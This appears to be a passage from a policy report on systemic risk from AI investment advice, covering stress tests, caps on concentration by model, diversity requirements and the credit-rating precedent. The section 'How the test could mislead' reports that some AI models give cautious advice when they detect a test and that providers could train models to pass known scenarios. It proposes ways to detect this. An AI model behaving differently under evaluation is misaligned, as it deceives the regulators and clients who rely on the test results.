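The effect attributed to AI also depends on the baseline. If the same clients would have sold $20 billion on human advice, the fall without AI would have been 0.8%, so AI would account for only about 0.2 percentage points of the 1.0% fall.

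### Where the price estimate breaks down

The evidence for the square-root rule comes mainly from large orders by single institutions in single securities. When money leaves the whole share market at once, there may be fewer investors to buy. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that each dollar moved out of US shares lowers their total value by about $5. At that rate, sales of $30 billion would lower a $10 trillion market by 1.5%, and sales of $100 billion would lower it by 5%. An authority should report both estimates, because they differ most when agents carry out all the advice, which is the case it should worry about most.

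The rule also gives the same answer whether the selling takes a day or a week. Over five days, normal volume is five times as large, but typical price moves are √5 times as large, and the two effects cancel. The rule therefore can't show the benefit of slower selling, which comes from giving buyers time to arrive.

Estimates of how AI-driven sales would affect a market are least reliable where trading is thin. Investors trade only about £1 billion of investment-grade sterling corporate bonds a day, and a Bank of England exercise showed that buyers can run out. An authority would do better there to compare the expected sales directly with the amount that banks and other investors say they would buy. In that exercise, a further £1 billion of sales by savers leaving bond funds would have raised unmet sell orders from about £3 billion to about £4 billion.

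### How the test could mislead

Some AI models behave differently when they are being tested, as Breeden pointed out in June. A model that detects a test might give cautious textbook advice that it would not give a worried client. A provider could also train its model to do well on a scenario the provider had seen before. To detect either problem, the authority could ask the same questions, at least those about real events, through ordinary accounts that the provider cannot identify. It could also compare the test results with anonymous records of the advice clients received on a day of market stress. A large gap would mean that the test had measured how the model behaves when tested, not how it advises clients.

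AI products are updated so often that a test as slow as the Bank of England's exercise would describe products that no longer existed. The authority could put a fixed set of perhaps 50 questions to each product every week. If a product's answers shifted, the authority would know that the product had changed and the full test needed repeating. It should keep the questions secret and replace some regularly.

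Randomness is easier to handle because a market-wide total averages out the different answers that the same client may get on different days. If individual recommendations typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, an average of 20 independent answers will typically be off by about 4.5 points, and an average of 500 by about 0.9. Running the whole test twice would show whether the sample was large enough.

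If the result depends on how the authority words the scenario, collecting more answers will not help. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, fewer copies of a model left the imaginary fund when the instructions did not mention funds or investing. The authority should therefore write several versions of each scenario. If one version leads to $10 billion of sales and another to $60 billion, it should publish the range and treat the average with caution.

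Many chatbots remember earlier conversations, but a test account starts with none. A client who has spent months telling a chatbot how much she fears losing money may get more cautious advice than a test account would. Memory could make advice more varied, because clients have different histories, or more closely tied to the public mood, because many clients become anxious at once. The authority could give half of its test accounts several weeks of invented conversations and leave the other half blank. If the two groups got different advice, results from blank accounts alone would be unreliable. Real conversations that clients had agreed to share would be better than invented ones.

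The largest uncertainty is how many people would follow the advice. Surveys cover ordinary times, but frightened people may follow advice more readily, or freeze and do nothing. A wealth platform can compare its advice with its clients' later trades, but a chatbot company usually cannot see its users' brokerage trades.

Automation could quickly change how often AI advice leads to action. Breeden said in June that shoppers still mostly used agents for recommendations and made the purchase themselves. Business Quarter reports that 46% of UK financial firms had deployed agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These percentages count firms, not money, and the agents may do only routine office work.

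The authority can check its stress test against real market falls. On the day of a fall, it could give the AI products the actual news, predict how much clients of the main platforms would sell, and compare the prediction with the platforms' records a week later. If the test repeatedly predicted $30 billion of sales when clients sold $5 billion, the authority would need to lower its estimate of how often clients act on the advice, or redesign the test.

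### What a failed test should trigger

A bank that fails a stress test can raise capital, but this remedy would not work for a company that supplies an AI model. The company has no capital ratio, and holding more money would not stop its users from selling. The Bank of England avoided this problem in its system-wide exercise by using the results to direct policy work rather than to pass or fail individual firms.

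A test of AI advice should at least define in advance what result would be worrying. The authority could set a simple threshold by comparing the sales caused by the advice with the market's capacity to absorb them. For sterling corporate bonds, where banks would buy about £4 billion in a crisis, it might act if AI advice alone could produce sales of £2 billion, though the exact figure is a matter of judgement. To reduce false alarms, it could require the result to hold under several scenarios and wordings, and to be clearly worse than the result for human advisers.

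The obvious first step is to talk to the companies concerned. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told Parliament the Bank of England would tend to raise any problem it found with AI in markets first with the firms involved and then with regulators. This may be enough if the cause is a simple error, such as a model that misreads a technical term and gives clients a false warning that a healthy fund is failing. The provider can correct the error, and the authority can rerun the test.

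If the advice is reasonable for each client, what the provider should do is much less clear. It could pass the test by instructing the model to recommend holding, but clients with good reason to sell would get worse advice, and the advice would be as uniform as before. Regulators who pressed for this change would also share the blame if the asset kept falling. They should be wary of any fix that changes the direction of the advice without making it more varied or spreading out the trades.

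A better substitute for capital is to strengthen those who would have to cope with the selling. If the test showed that savers would leave bond funds together, regulators could ask those funds to hold more cash or charge departing investors the full cost of selling. Central banks could prepare to lend against the assets most likely to be dumped. Some evidence suggests that this approach works. In a 2022 crisis, UK pension schemes and the leveraged funds that serve them sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks. Regulators then told the funds to hold larger buffers. In the Bank of England's exercise, which used a slightly smaller rise in yields, all types of investment firm and fund sold a combined total of about £4.7 billion. Buffers were one of several reasons for the difference. The leveraged funds had also cut their borrowing.

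This approach makes funds and their investors pay for a risk that AI companies help to create, and gives those companies little reason to change their products. If the same product kept failing, an authority would have a stronger case for regulating the advice itself or the speed of the trades that follow it.

If an authority published the full results, clients might learn that a popular model would advise everyone to sell a certain type of fund, and they would have reason to sell first. The authority could instead publish the total sales and the price estimates, as the Bank of England did for its exercise, and give the details of each product only to its provider. The first few tests should probably have no automatic consequences, because an authority cannot know whether a failure reflects a flaw in the advice or in the test until it has compared several predictions with real events.

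## Limits on concentration

An authority could cap the share of AI advice that comes from any one model, or charge more as that share grows. Bank regulators already use both methods on banks. Caps on AI advice would reduce herding only modestly, because different companies' models often agree, but they would limit the damage from a fault in a single model.

### Two templates from banking

One template limits how much a bank can lose when a single borrower fails. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* (2023), part of the international standards for banks, caps a bank's exposure to one counterparty at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses first. The cap is 15% when both parties are global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. A bank must report every exposure of 10% or more. It must also tell its supervisor immediately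 if it breaches the cap, and correct the breach quickly.

The other template, a capital surcharge, raises the cost of being large without forbidding it. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021) scores large banks in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links to other institutions, complexity, and substitutability (how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services). Each score is a share of the total for all banks in the sample, so a bank with 3% of total exposures gets 300 basis points for size. The score reflects how much damage the bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely it is to fail.

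The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* (2019) turns the score into a capital requirement. A bank that scores 130 to 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises with every 100 points, to 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5%. The top band began empty. If a bank enters it, the Committee will add a higher one, so that banks always have a reason not to grow further. A bank that moves up a band has 12 months to comply before it faces limits on its dividends.

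Copying the Basel Committee's cap on the substitutability score would be a mistake, because a similar cap for AI providers would give the largest discount to the most dominant one. The Committee caps the score at 500 because that category had counted for more than intended at banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody (looking after other people's securities). Its *Global systemically important banks* (2019), an earlier version of the scoring rules, includes an example of an invented bank that holds a fifth of all assets in custody. The cap cuts the bank's overall score from 350 to 283 and its surcharge from 2% to 1.5%.

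The categories would also need to change, because substitutability indicates how much harm an outage would do. A score for herding should cover how much money follows a model, how much of that money is traded without anyone's approval, and how closely the model's advice matches that of other models.

### Three versions for AI advice

| | What the authority counts | Who must comply | What happens at the threshold |
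|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-level limit | The share of a firm's advised money that rests on one model | Banks, brokers and wealth platforms | The firm moves some clients to another model |
| System-level limit | One model's share of all AI-advised money | The AI provider, or the firms that use the model | The model takes on no more advised money |
| Surcharge | One model's share of all AI-advised money | The AI provider, or the firms that use the model | The charge rises, but growth can continue |

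A firm-level limit is the easiest to enforce, since regulated firms know how much money their clients have and which model advises each client. But a 25% limit would force every firm to run at least four models, which a small wealth app could hardly afford to test and maintain. A 50% limit would be more practical, but twenty firms could all comply by dividing their clients between the same two popular models, leaving the whole system dependent on those two.

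The limit would also forbid a harmless arrangement. If five firms of equal size each relied entirely on a different model, all five would breach it, although no model would advise on more than a fifth of their combined money.

A system-level limit addresses the problem more directly, but a provider could breach it without doing anything. If a competitor closed, some of its customers would move to the market leader and raise its share. Forcing a quick correction could cause the herding that the limit is meant to prevent, because clients who all moved to a new model in the same week might all be advised to change their portfolios. For a similar reason, the Basel rules let supervisors accept a breach of the limit on exposures between banks in a crisis. An AI limit would need the same flexibility, and providers would probably need a year to correct a breach in normal times.

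The choice of denominator matters too. The Basel limit compares an exposure with the bank's capital, which is its capacity to absorb a loss. For AI advice, the nearest equivalent is the market's capacity to absorb sales. In the earlier stress test, AI advised on $500 billion and recommended selling 20% of it, and clients with 30% of the money followed. Each $100 billion that a model advises on therefore produces $6 billion of sales. If the authority wanted no single model to cause sales of more than $10 billion, a quarter of that market's daily trading, it would have to limit each model to about $167 billion, or a third of the advised money. If AI-advised money doubled, the limit would fall to a sixth of the total, whereas a fixed percentage limit would let the potential sales double.

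To track the Herfindahl index, a surcharge should rise with the square of a provider's market share, so the rate per dollar should be proportional to the share. At one basis point a year for every 10 percentage points of share, a provider that advises on 80% of the $500 billion would pay 8 basis points on $400 billion, or $320 million a year. A provider with the other 20% would pay 2 basis points on $100 billion, or $20 million.

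The charge might not change much. If providers passed it on, a client with $20,000 would pay $16 a year for the larger provider and $4 for the smaller, and many people would pay $12 more to keep an adviser they like. The bank surcharge also makes the bank less likely to fail, because the bank holds extra capital. A charge on an AI provider adds no such protection unless the authority spends the revenue on it.

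### How much a cap would reduce herding

A cap on market share also caps the Herfindahl index. If no provider can have more than 25%, the most concentrated market possible has four equal providers and an index of 0.25. Putting the index into the formula for the effective number of independent advisers, with 48% of the variation in models' views common to all providers (*c*) and 40% of the variation in advice due to clients' own circumstances (*h*), gives the following:

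| Cap on each provider's share | Most concentrated market allowed | Herfindahl index | Effective number of advisers | Reduction in the typical swing in demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Today's chatbot market, with one provider at 80% | 0.66 | 2.0 | – |
| 50% | Two equal providers | 0.50 | 2.3 | 5% |
| 40% | Shares of 40%, 40% and 20% | 0.36 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 25% | Four equal providers | 0.25 | 2.7 | 14% |
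| 10% | Ten equal providers | 0.10 | 3.1 | 20% |
| Close to 0% | Countless tiny providers | 0 | 3.5 | 24% |

Even a 25% cap, which would require the largest provider to lose more than two thirds of its share, would make the typical swing in demand only 14% smaller. The resulting price moves would shrink by about 7% under the square-root rule.

The benefit of a cap depends heavily on how much the models have in common. If they shared nothing, a 25% cap would raise the effective number from 2.5 to 6.7. If they shared 78%, the number would rise only from 1.8 to 2.0. An authority should therefore measure how similar the models are before it imposes a cap.

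A cap would also be easiest to enforce where it is least needed. Regulated firms mostly buy access to models through the business market, where the three largest providers have 40%, 27% and 21% of spending, according to figures Kohli uses. A 40% cap would not require any of them to shrink, and equalising four providers would raise the effective number only from about 2.65 to 2.73. Concentration is much higher among the chatbots that savers use directly, which financial regulators have the least control over.

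In Kohli's simulation, splitting the market among ten equal providers made no measurable difference to the losses from market-wide selling, which came mostly from automatic rules. The simulation covers only large US shares, so it might miss an effect in markets where a shared opinion leads investors to sell a whole class of assets, such as corporate bonds.

### Protection against one faulty model

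The case for a cap is stronger when a single model goes wrong. A bad update might make it misread a routine announcement as a default, or an attacker might feed it false news. Other companies' models would be unaffected, so the volume of resulting sales would depend on the faulty model's market share, which a cap would limit.

In the stress-test example, a false alarm at a provider with 80% of the advised money would cause $24 billion of sales and a price fall of about 0.9%, compared with $7.5 billion and 0.5% at a provider with 25%. The benefit of limiting concentration appears larger in Kohli's simulation, where a false signal at a provider with 80% of clients did more than five times as much damage as one at a provider with 10%.

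Splitting the market among more providers makes faults more frequent. If each model has the same chance of failing in a given year, ten providers will have, on average, ten times as many failures as one. Small providers may also have less money for security and testing. A cap therefore replaces rare, large shocks with more frequent, smaller ones. This usually helps financial stability, because a market can absorb several small shocks more easily than one large shock that forces leveraged investors to sell.

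A widely used model may also attract more attacks. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that an attacker's potential gain grows with the number of AI agents that rely on a model, while the cost of breaking into it may stay the same. In their illustrative example, a profit-seeking attacker starts to prefer the shared model once about 36 agents depend on it, and a saboteur who cares less about cost does so at about five. Real models have millions of users, so a provider would remain an attractive target even if a limit cut its share from 80% to 25%. The limit would mainly reduce the damage from a successful attack rather than the number of attempts.

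### One model under several names

The obvious way to evade a cap is to sell the same model under several brands. Suppose a provider with 80% of the market licenses its model to four apps, each with 20%, and an unrelated provider has the remaining 20%. Counting models instead of brands raises the concentration index from 0.20 to 0.68 and lowers the number of independent advisers from 2.9 to 2.0.

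Banks have tried similar tricks with borrowers and funds, and three of the Basel Committee's defences would transfer well:

- **Connected counterparties.** A bank must treat two borrowers as one if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other. An AI rule could likewise group models that have the same owner or derive from the same base model. It could also group a model with any other whose answers its developer used to train it.
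- **Look-through.** A bank that invests in a fund must usually count the fund's larger holdings as its own exposures. Similarly, a wealth app would have to report the underlying model and version, even if it buys access through a reseller.
- **The unknown client.** If a bank cannot identify what a fund holds, it must add all such exposures together and treat them as one counterparty. An authority could treat all undisclosed models as a single model with a single cap, which would give resellers a strong reason to disclose.

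The Basel rules ignore very small holdings, but a bank must be able to show that it has not split a large exposure into many small ones to escape the limit. AI rules would need a similar requirement, because launching another app costs much less than setting up another fund.

Grouping models by origin does not always work, because two companies might adapt the same freely available model so heavily that their advice differs, while models with no common origin might give nearly identical advice. The authority could put the same client questions to two products and group them if their answers were as closely correlated as repeated answers from one model, but it would then be regulating similarity rather than market share.

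### What clients would lose

A cap forces some people to use a model they did not choose. In the $500 billion example, a 40% cap on a provider with 80% would move $200 billion to other models. If those models' advice earned clients 10 basis points a year less, clients would lose $200 million a year, while demand swings would be about 10% smaller. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models agree more closely. This suggests that weaker models might make the advice more varied, but partly because they make more mistakes.

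The loss of scale may be less serious. Developing a foundation model is expensive, but investment advice is a small part of these models' use, so a cap on it would leave most of a provider's revenue intact. The cap would do more harm to finance-specific work, such as testing advice on realistic clients and keeping records for regulators. A provider limited to a tenth of the market might decide that this work was not worth the cost.

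Rationing a public chatbot would be even harder. The provider does not know how much money a user will invest on its advice, and often cannot tell whether a question about a company comes from an investor, a student or a job applicant. If it refused financial questions after reaching its limit, users could rephrase them or claim to be writing an essay. Refusals would also be most common in a market fall, when more people ask, and frightened savers who get no answer may sell anyway.

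The provider could instead pass some financial questions to another company's model. This would keep the service running, but users would get advice from a company they had not chosen, and the two companies would have to agree on who was liable for it. For these reasons, a workable cap would probably cover only regulated firms at first.

### Who has proposed limits

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, make the most direct proposal: cap reliance on any single foundation model and impose a charge that rises with concentration, similar to the surcharge on large banks. They argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, so authorities have to limit dependence on it in advance.

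They also explain why firms would not do this voluntarily. In their model of contagion between firms, each firm spends money to prevent harm that could come back to it, but ignores the harm it could pass to others. Persuading firms to cooperate would not help, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. In an example with 200 firms, a compulsory minimum level of prevention cut expected harm by 39%. But the numbers are illustrative, and the harm comes from cyberattacks and dangerous actions by AI agents, not from similar advice that is sensible for each client. Kohli argues that authorities should deal with that problem by regulating the automatic trading rules instead.

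The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) suggests milder measures. It says limits on large exposures may need adjusting for AI, and supervisors could require more capital from a bank whose use of AI they consider imprudent. A bank that used the most popular model carefully would presumably not need extra capital, so this requirement would do little to reduce concentration.

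The Mills Review, a study of AI in UK financial services for the FCA, warned that firms could come to depend on a few technology providers for critical operations (Insurance Journal, 2026). The FCA does not have to act on the review's recommendations. An obstacle, according to The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, is that the FCA does not regulate the handful of US companies behind the largest models.

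*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) argues against targeting size and concentration in algorithmic trading. It recommends that supervisors instead measure how closely funds' positions or forecasting errors match, and tolerate less similarity when a country's economy is weak. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the common part of the models' views matters more than market shares. But supervisors would first have to build the measure, whereas regulated firms could fairly soon report which models they use.

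### Leaving it to competition law

Competition authorities could try to reduce concentration without rationing access. The ESRB's advisers see competition policy as the usual remedy when a critical service has too few suppliers, but they warn that it is difficult to apply in technology, where network effects favour large companies.

Limits on concentration could target the ties between AI companies and their investors. SUERF's *Unpacking the AI supply chain* reports that large technology companies supplied 67% of the funding for generative AI start-ups in 2023, and describes deals that tied OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud service and Anthropic to Amazon's. Looser ties could make it easier for new providers to get funding and computing power.

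Rules could also target how model providers treat the companies that build on their models. *AI Neutrality* (2026) cites a case in which Anthropic stopped xAI, a competitor, from using Anthropic's models through Cursor, a coding tool made by a third company. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose barring providers from unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality against companies that compete with them. Such a rule would protect an independent wealth app if its model provider launched a competing app. It would not necessarily make advice more varied, because 50 successful apps could all run on the same model.

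This rule could also conflict with a cap. A provider that reached the cap would have to turn customers away, and might start with those that compete with it. An authority that wanted both policies would have to decide how to allocate the remaining capacity, for example by auction or in order of application.

Regulators who rely on competition don't have to estimate how much money follows each model's advice or keep a list of approved providers, which Adrian fears would push firms toward the same choices. Customers can also move to a better model as soon as one appears. But competition law generally punishes unfair conduct, so a company that wins 80% of the market with a better product has broken no rule. Cases can also take years, and a model's share of financial advice could change in months.

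Competition may even make the models more alike if companies train them on similar data and compete for the top score on the same tests. Suppose competition reduced the largest provider's share from 80% to 25% but raised the common part of the models' views from 48% to 78%. The effective number of independent advisers would still be 2.0.

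## Requirements for diversity

A diversity requirement would oblige firms to make some part of their advice differ from their competitors', whereas a cap on market share leaves the models as alike as before. The requirement could apply to the provider, the model, its training data, the information it reads, its objective, or the facts about the client that it uses. Rules about providers and models are the easiest to enforce but probably the least effective, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

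### Why firms would not choose diversity themselves

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can do harm even in normal conditions, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than any alternative. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the top remaining candidate on its list.

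In a simplified version with invented numbers, only one of three candidates is good. A firm's own evaluator ranks that candidate first 70% of the time and last the other 30%. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 85% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

| | Chance that either firm hires the good candidate | Chance for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 91% | 45.5% |
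| Both use the algorithm | 85% | 42.5% |

Both firms do worse with the better tool because it makes the same mistakes for both. Yet neither would give it up alone. A firm that went back to its own evaluator while its rival kept the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time when it hired first, but only 10.5% of the time (0.15 × 0.7) when it hired second. Its average would be about 40%, below the 42.5% it gets by keeping the algorithm.

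The harm depends on how accurate the algorithm is. If it failed less than 9% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. If it failed more than about 18% of the time, a firm whose rival used it would prefer its own evaluator.

The losses can also be tiny. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's payoff is 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

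Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people jobless than many separate ones would. This argument does not carry over to financial advice, because the number of sellers is not fixed. Everyone using a shared model can receive advice to sell, and each sale lowers the price for the rest.

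Hedden and Raghavan also show that an algorithm that combines many others can choose better candidates than the separate algorithms do. An investment adviser built this way might give excellent advice, but all its clients would still hear the same opinion.

Financial firms have even less reason to differ than the firms in the hiring model, since much of the damage from simultaneous selling falls on others. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* therefore treats model diversity as a public good and predicts that a regulator will achieve little by merely urging firms to differ.

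### Different models, same mistakes

The simplest requirement would be that each firm use models from at least two providers. Its effect depends on how often the models fail together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

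On the first leaderboard, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often, but agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A firm that followed a two-provider rule by choosing the best model from each company might therefore get two very similar advisers. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider in their much smaller trading experiment.

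Models with different names can also behave almost identically. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who is not the Kohli behind the wealth-management simulation, worked out how many independent opinions such a group provides. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For *k* models, the number of independent votes is

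*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.391].

| Models used | Independent votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 |

The corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions. People are far from independent too, but the models were more alike.

Mistakes on language puzzles are only a rough guide to investment advice, and some evidence suggests more diversity among models. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and Llama have different risk profiles, with GPT and Llama differing on every question about risk tolerance. But models with different risk profiles can still start advising caution on the same day. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found very similar broad patterns of advice when it switched to other models.

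Telling models to be different may not work either. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models' choices are much more alike than people's when nobody rewards them for agreeing. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), experiments by Ballestero and colleagues found that models stayed about as similar when rewarded for differing, whereas people started to differ.

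A two-provider rule is still better than no rule. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants were less likely to be rejected by every firm when firms used different models than when all used the same one. But when 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a different model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent.

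### What else a rule could require

| What must differ | How an authority could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Contracts and invoices | Competitors' models share many errors |
| Model | Logs of the model and version behind each answer | Two names may hide nearly identical behaviour |
| Training data | Providers' own records | Outsiders can rarely verify them |
| Information sources | Logs of the documents behind each answer | Every source reports a major event |
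| Objective | The product's standing instructions, plus test questions | Different wording may lead to the same advice |
| Client facts | Changing one fact at a time to see whether the advice moves | Many clients' circumstances can change at once |

**Training data** is the least practical target. Danielsson notes that even open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, learn from much the same data as the leading commercial ones. A financial regulator could hardly order a company to train a general-purpose model on different text just to diversify the model's investment advice.

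**Information sources** are easier to change, and there is evidence that they matter. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a menu of 20 products, with and without web search. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), web search raised the overlap between clients' portfolios from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4, the most capable model, and also raised it for two of the other three. This happened even though each portfolio became better diversified.

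An authority could require each firm to draw partly on sources that few of its competitors use, and measure the overlap from the logs. This would help most against false news. If a planted story appeared in the sources of only a quarter of products, the other three quarters would not repeat it. The requirement would do little when a bank had actually failed and every source reported it.

**Objectives** can differ too. AI traders in Lopez-Lira's simulated market followed the strategies he assigned them, so a wealth app could let clients choose an objective, such as steady income or long-term growth. The authority would have to test the advice as well as read the AI's instructions, since the advice for both objectives might be to sell in a crash.

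**Client facts** look like the most promising source of diversity, because today's models seem to make poor use of them. For most of the models Ross and Lo tested, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the weight in predicting the recommended portfolio. Age and time horizon counted for much less, and income for very little. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports that changing only a household's answer about risk moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points for the households whose answer changed. Asking the same question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points on average.

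A model that relies mainly on how much loss clients say they can bear could make herding worse in a crash. If many frightened clients tell it that they can no longer bear losses, it will advise them all to sell. A model that gave more weight to when each client needs the money might advise a 64-year-old about to retire to sell some shares and a 30-year-old to hold.

To check compliance, the authority could use Ross and Lo's measure, which applies the Herfindahl index formula to the weight each client fact carries. If risk tolerance has 80% of the weight and two other facts have 10% each, the score is 0.66. If ten facts count equally, it is 0.10. The authority should apply the measure to changes in advice after bad news as well as to the initial portfolio. Advisers already have a legal duty to consider a client's full circumstances, so regulators may be able to start by interpreting existing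 duties more strictly.

### Checking the results

An authority could also leave the method to firms and test whether their advice differs. *Algorithmic Intermediation* observes that supervisors already review models one fund at a time and suggests using those reviews to measure correlation across funds.

Comparing models in pairs is not enough, however. Suppose three models, A, B and C, face four equally likely events in two imaginary markets:

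| Event | Models that say "sell" in market 1 | Models that say "sell" in market 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both markets, each model outputs "sell" in half of the events and each pair does so together in a quarter of them, so the correlation between any two models is zero. But all three models output "sell" together in a quarter of the events in market 2 and never in market 1.

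Language models seem to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the predicted rate. The exact ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number. Still, a compliance test should count how often nearly all products recommend selling the same asset, and give extra weight to severe scenarios.

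A test of results also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If five firms' products are too similar, each can argue that the other four should change. Ordering the newest firm to change would discourage entry. It would be fairer to put the duty to change on the firms whose advice moves the most money.

### The credit-rating precedent

Financial authorities have already tried to reduce dependence on a few shared opinions in the case of credit ratings. A credit rating is an agency's view of how likely a borrower is to repay, and three agencies (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) dominate the business. Before the 2008 crisis, regulations and private contracts relied on their ratings, so a downgrade could require a bank to hold more capital, a borrower to hand over more collateral, or a fund to sell the downgraded debt.

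Suppose ten funds each hold £500 million of a company's bonds, and their rules allow only bonds rated investment grade. If the rating falls just below that line, they must sell £5 billion of bonds between them, even if all ten managers think the company is sound. Regulators call this a cliff effect. *Reducing Role of Credit Ratings Would Aid Markets* (2010) summarises an IMF analysis that concluded ratings had inadvertently contributed to instability in the financial crisis and later in government debt.

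The FSB's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) told authorities to remove references to ratings from laws and regulations wherever possible, once they had suitable alternatives. Banks and investors were to make their own assessments and use ratings only as one input. To encourage this, the FSB suggested that supervisors could:

- limit the share of a portfolio that relies solely on ratings;
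- require banks to assess all their large exposures themselves;
- demand more capital for investments that a bank has not assessed.

All three would transfer to AI advice. A supervisor could, for example, limit the share of a firm's recommendations that rest on a model's opinion alone. The FSB also warned that writing ratings into rules had seemed to give them an official "seal of approval" that weakened investors' own judgement.

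The results of efforts to reduce reliance on credit ratings are hard to measure. The FSB began reviewing countries' progress in 2013, but the Basel Committee's current capital rules still use ratings in countries that allow it, though banks must also make their own checks.

EU law also tried to spread the ratings business among more agencies. A company that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider at least one with no more than 10% of the market, and must record its decision if it chooses none, according to ESMA (2024), the EU's markets regulator. By 2012 revenue, 19 of the 22 agency groups in the EU were small enough to qualify, with less than 10% of the market, according to Keogh, an executive at the rating agency DBRS. The UK kept a version of the rule after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* says the regulator is still working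 to understand how effective it is.

The EU also imposed rotation, but only for re-securitisations, which are securities backed by other repackaged loans. An agency generally had to stop rating new ones from the same source after four years. Such a narrow rule could do little to vary opinion across the bond market.

A similar "consider and record" duty for AI would cost little but be weak, because a firm could write the same justification every year. Compulsory rotation would be riskier than it was for ratings, and the authority would have to stagger the changes to avoid causing herding.

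It is more useful to keep shared opinions out of binding rules. Regulations and fund contracts should not require a sale because a particular model's assessment has changed, and regulators should not treat the use of a popular model as proof that a firm took proper care.

### What diversity would cost clients

The most obvious objection to requiring diversity is that some clients would get worse advice. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms made the best choices when they used each AI company's latest model, although those models were more alike than randomly selected ones. In Guneet Kohli's tests, the best single model matched or beat the whole panel.

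An authority could require variety only among models of similar quality. Chen found that, at matched quality, a varied group of models outperformed repeated answers from a single model. But a high minimum standard would exclude weaker models, and more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. The authority would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for variety. It could not leave that choice to clients, because they gain little from the added stability.

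Another objection concerns random variation. A firm could comply by adding a random adjustment to each client's recommendation, but this would cost clients money. In standard portfolio theory, the yearly cost is roughly

½ × *γ* × *σ*² × *s*²,

where *γ* measures how much the client dislikes risk, *σ* is the yearly volatility of shares, and *s* is the typical size of the random error in the client's share allocation. With *γ* at 4, volatility at 20% and an error of 10 percentage points, the cost is 0.08% a year, or $16 on $20,000. Doubling the error quadruples the cost.

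Adding independent random adjustments to each client's advice would bring clients almost no benefit, because the adjustments cancel out across a large crowd. It could also make a compliance test misleading. Suppose the correlation between two clients' advice is 0.6. Adding noise as variable as the original advice would halve it to 0.3, and the number of independent advisers would appear to rise from 1.7 to 3.3. Yet a million clients would still sell about as much in total as before. The authority should therefore measure the swing in total demand, in money terms, as well as the correlation.

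Randomly assigning clients to different models of similar quality is more useful, since this can change the shared part of the advice. But two people in identical circumstances would get different recommendations, and the firm would have to explain why.

Hedden and Raghavan raise another drawback of diversity, which is that a bad outcome may be harder to trace to its cause and correct with several algorithms than with one. Supervisors who require variety will have more models to inspect.

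### How regulation can make models alike

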